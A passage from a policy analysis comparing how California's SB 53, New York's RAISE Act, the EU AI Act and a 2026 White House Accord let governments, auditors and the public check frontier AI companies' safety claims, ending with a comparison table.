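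A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million. If the company stood to gain $10 million by hiding a bad result, that fine would make the lie unprofitable even if the chance of being caught were only about 4%. One maximum fine under SB 53 is smaller than the $10 million gain, so the lie would still be profitable even if the company were certain to be caught.

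The AI Office can check much more than the public can. For the capability claim, a European customer may see a short summary of the company's tests, while the AI Office can read the full report, ask for the results behind it and have experts run their own tests. For the identity claim, the Office could compare the model the company gives it with the one on sale, preferably through ordinary accounts that the company cannot recognise as the Office's. For the procedure claim, it can ask for the records of a particular release. The public learns the outcome only if the Commission publishes it. People outside the EU may still benefit from these checks, since companies often release the same model everywhere.

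The completeness claim remains difficult to check. The Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, and a model used only for the company's own research may be exempt. Requests under Article 91 also concern a particular model, so officials need to know the model exists before they can ask about it. Providers must notify the Commission of large models, which reduces the problem, but officials still rely on the provider to report them.

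### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its wording. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and that stop them from hacking into systems.
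2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The agreement creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

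It originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the administration agreed to some on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

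The deadlines are in an odd order, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards the auditors will presumably use. This could help if the auditors point out what is vague or missing while the company is still writing the standards. But an auditor who helps write the standards is then partly checking their own work.

The Accord does not specify what an auditor may see, so one company could give its auditor a few documents and a week with the public product, while another provides the same access an employee has. It also does not require anyone to publish the results. Reports go to the board committee, and a damning one could stay there. The board can act on a private report, but the Accord also promises that its four layers will give customers and the public confidence, and customers cannot draw much confidence from a report they never see.

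The third gap is the definition of an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord should specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Without such rules, two companies could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026).

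Their commercial interest is a reason to be careful about the remedy, since an accreditation requirement could exclude nonprofits such as METR that know far more about AI models than most audit firms do. But they describe the gap accurately, as anyone can confirm from the text. Desai also accepts that technical evaluators and traditional auditors have different skills and that neither is automatically qualified to assess everything. If each company at least published its auditor's name, fee, access and assurance level, readers could judge the differences themselves.

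The government may learn more through a separate voluntary arrangement for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June, but the public cannot assess that arrangement either. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process. Officials may have good reasons to keep test questions and results secret, but those reasons hardly apply to a description of who tests what and under which rules.

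### Proposals for a federal law

The Accord's signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn their commitments into law. Congress could do so through a bill such as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), or it could replace the state laws altogether. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a weak federal law could leave the public with less information than it has now.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a stronger version in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its access provisions would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory for frontier companies and place evaluators inside them. The main benefit would be to stop a company from ending an evaluator's access because it disliked a finding. Anthropic already gives METR staff much of this access voluntarily, so a law would probably change more at companies that don't.

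The public benefit would depend on how much companies could still redact. A law could give evaluators a right to publish their conclusions without approval, require a redaction statement, and let a regulator see the full text and settle disputes over redactions.

Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Companies with large safety teams can absorb the cost of audits more easily than new competitors, and they might help write standards that match what they already do. Desai similarly worries that smaller developers may be unable to afford an expensive process.

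The objection about cost seems weak for rules limited to large developers. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, about 0.1% of the revenue at which a company counts as large in California. The objection would be much stronger against a law that required continuous auditing of every start-up. The worry about who writes the standards is more serious and applies at least as much to the Accord, under which each company sets its own. A public body that wrote the standards and approved the auditors would reduce the companies' influence, but it would need staff who understand the technology, and many of those people work for the companies.

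One argument for starting with disclosure alone is that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) gives this reason for calling mandatory transparency the right starting point. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against a right to inspect, because inspectors can ask new questions as the models change.

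### The regimes compared

The table covers the rules as of December 2026, including New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027. The last four rows show who could check each test claim using the powers or access the regime provides.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and Code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public receives | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments at release | The same, plus a list of large developers that have filed statements | Summary of training content; some summaries of frameworks and model reports | Nothing required |
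| Government receives | Incident reports; confidential summaries on internal use | The same, with a shorter deadline for incidents | Full model reports from companies that sign the Code; incident reports; documents on request | Nothing required |
| Who may test or inspect | Nobody | Nobody | The AI Office and experts it appoints | An auditor the company hires |
| Who checks the truth | The Attorney General, through a lawsuit | The Attorney General, through a lawsuit | The AI Office | The auditor, who reports to the board |
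| Maximum fine for a false statement | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None under the Accord |
| Capability | Nobody; readers see only the company's summary | Nobody; readers see only the company's summary | The AI Office can test the model, which can refute the claim or lend it some support | The auditor, if the company includes it in the scope |
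| Identity | Nobody | Nobody | The AI Office, by comparing the two models | The auditor, if the company includes it in the scope |
| Procedure | The public can spot contradictions between documents; the Attorney General can seek records in court | The same as California | The AI Office, by demanding records | The auditor, against standards the company wrote |
| Completeness | Nobody; the state gets partial information on internal use | Nobody; the state gets partial information on internal use | Nobody fully; the AI Office learns of models that companies notify | Nobody, unless the auditor gets access to the whole company |
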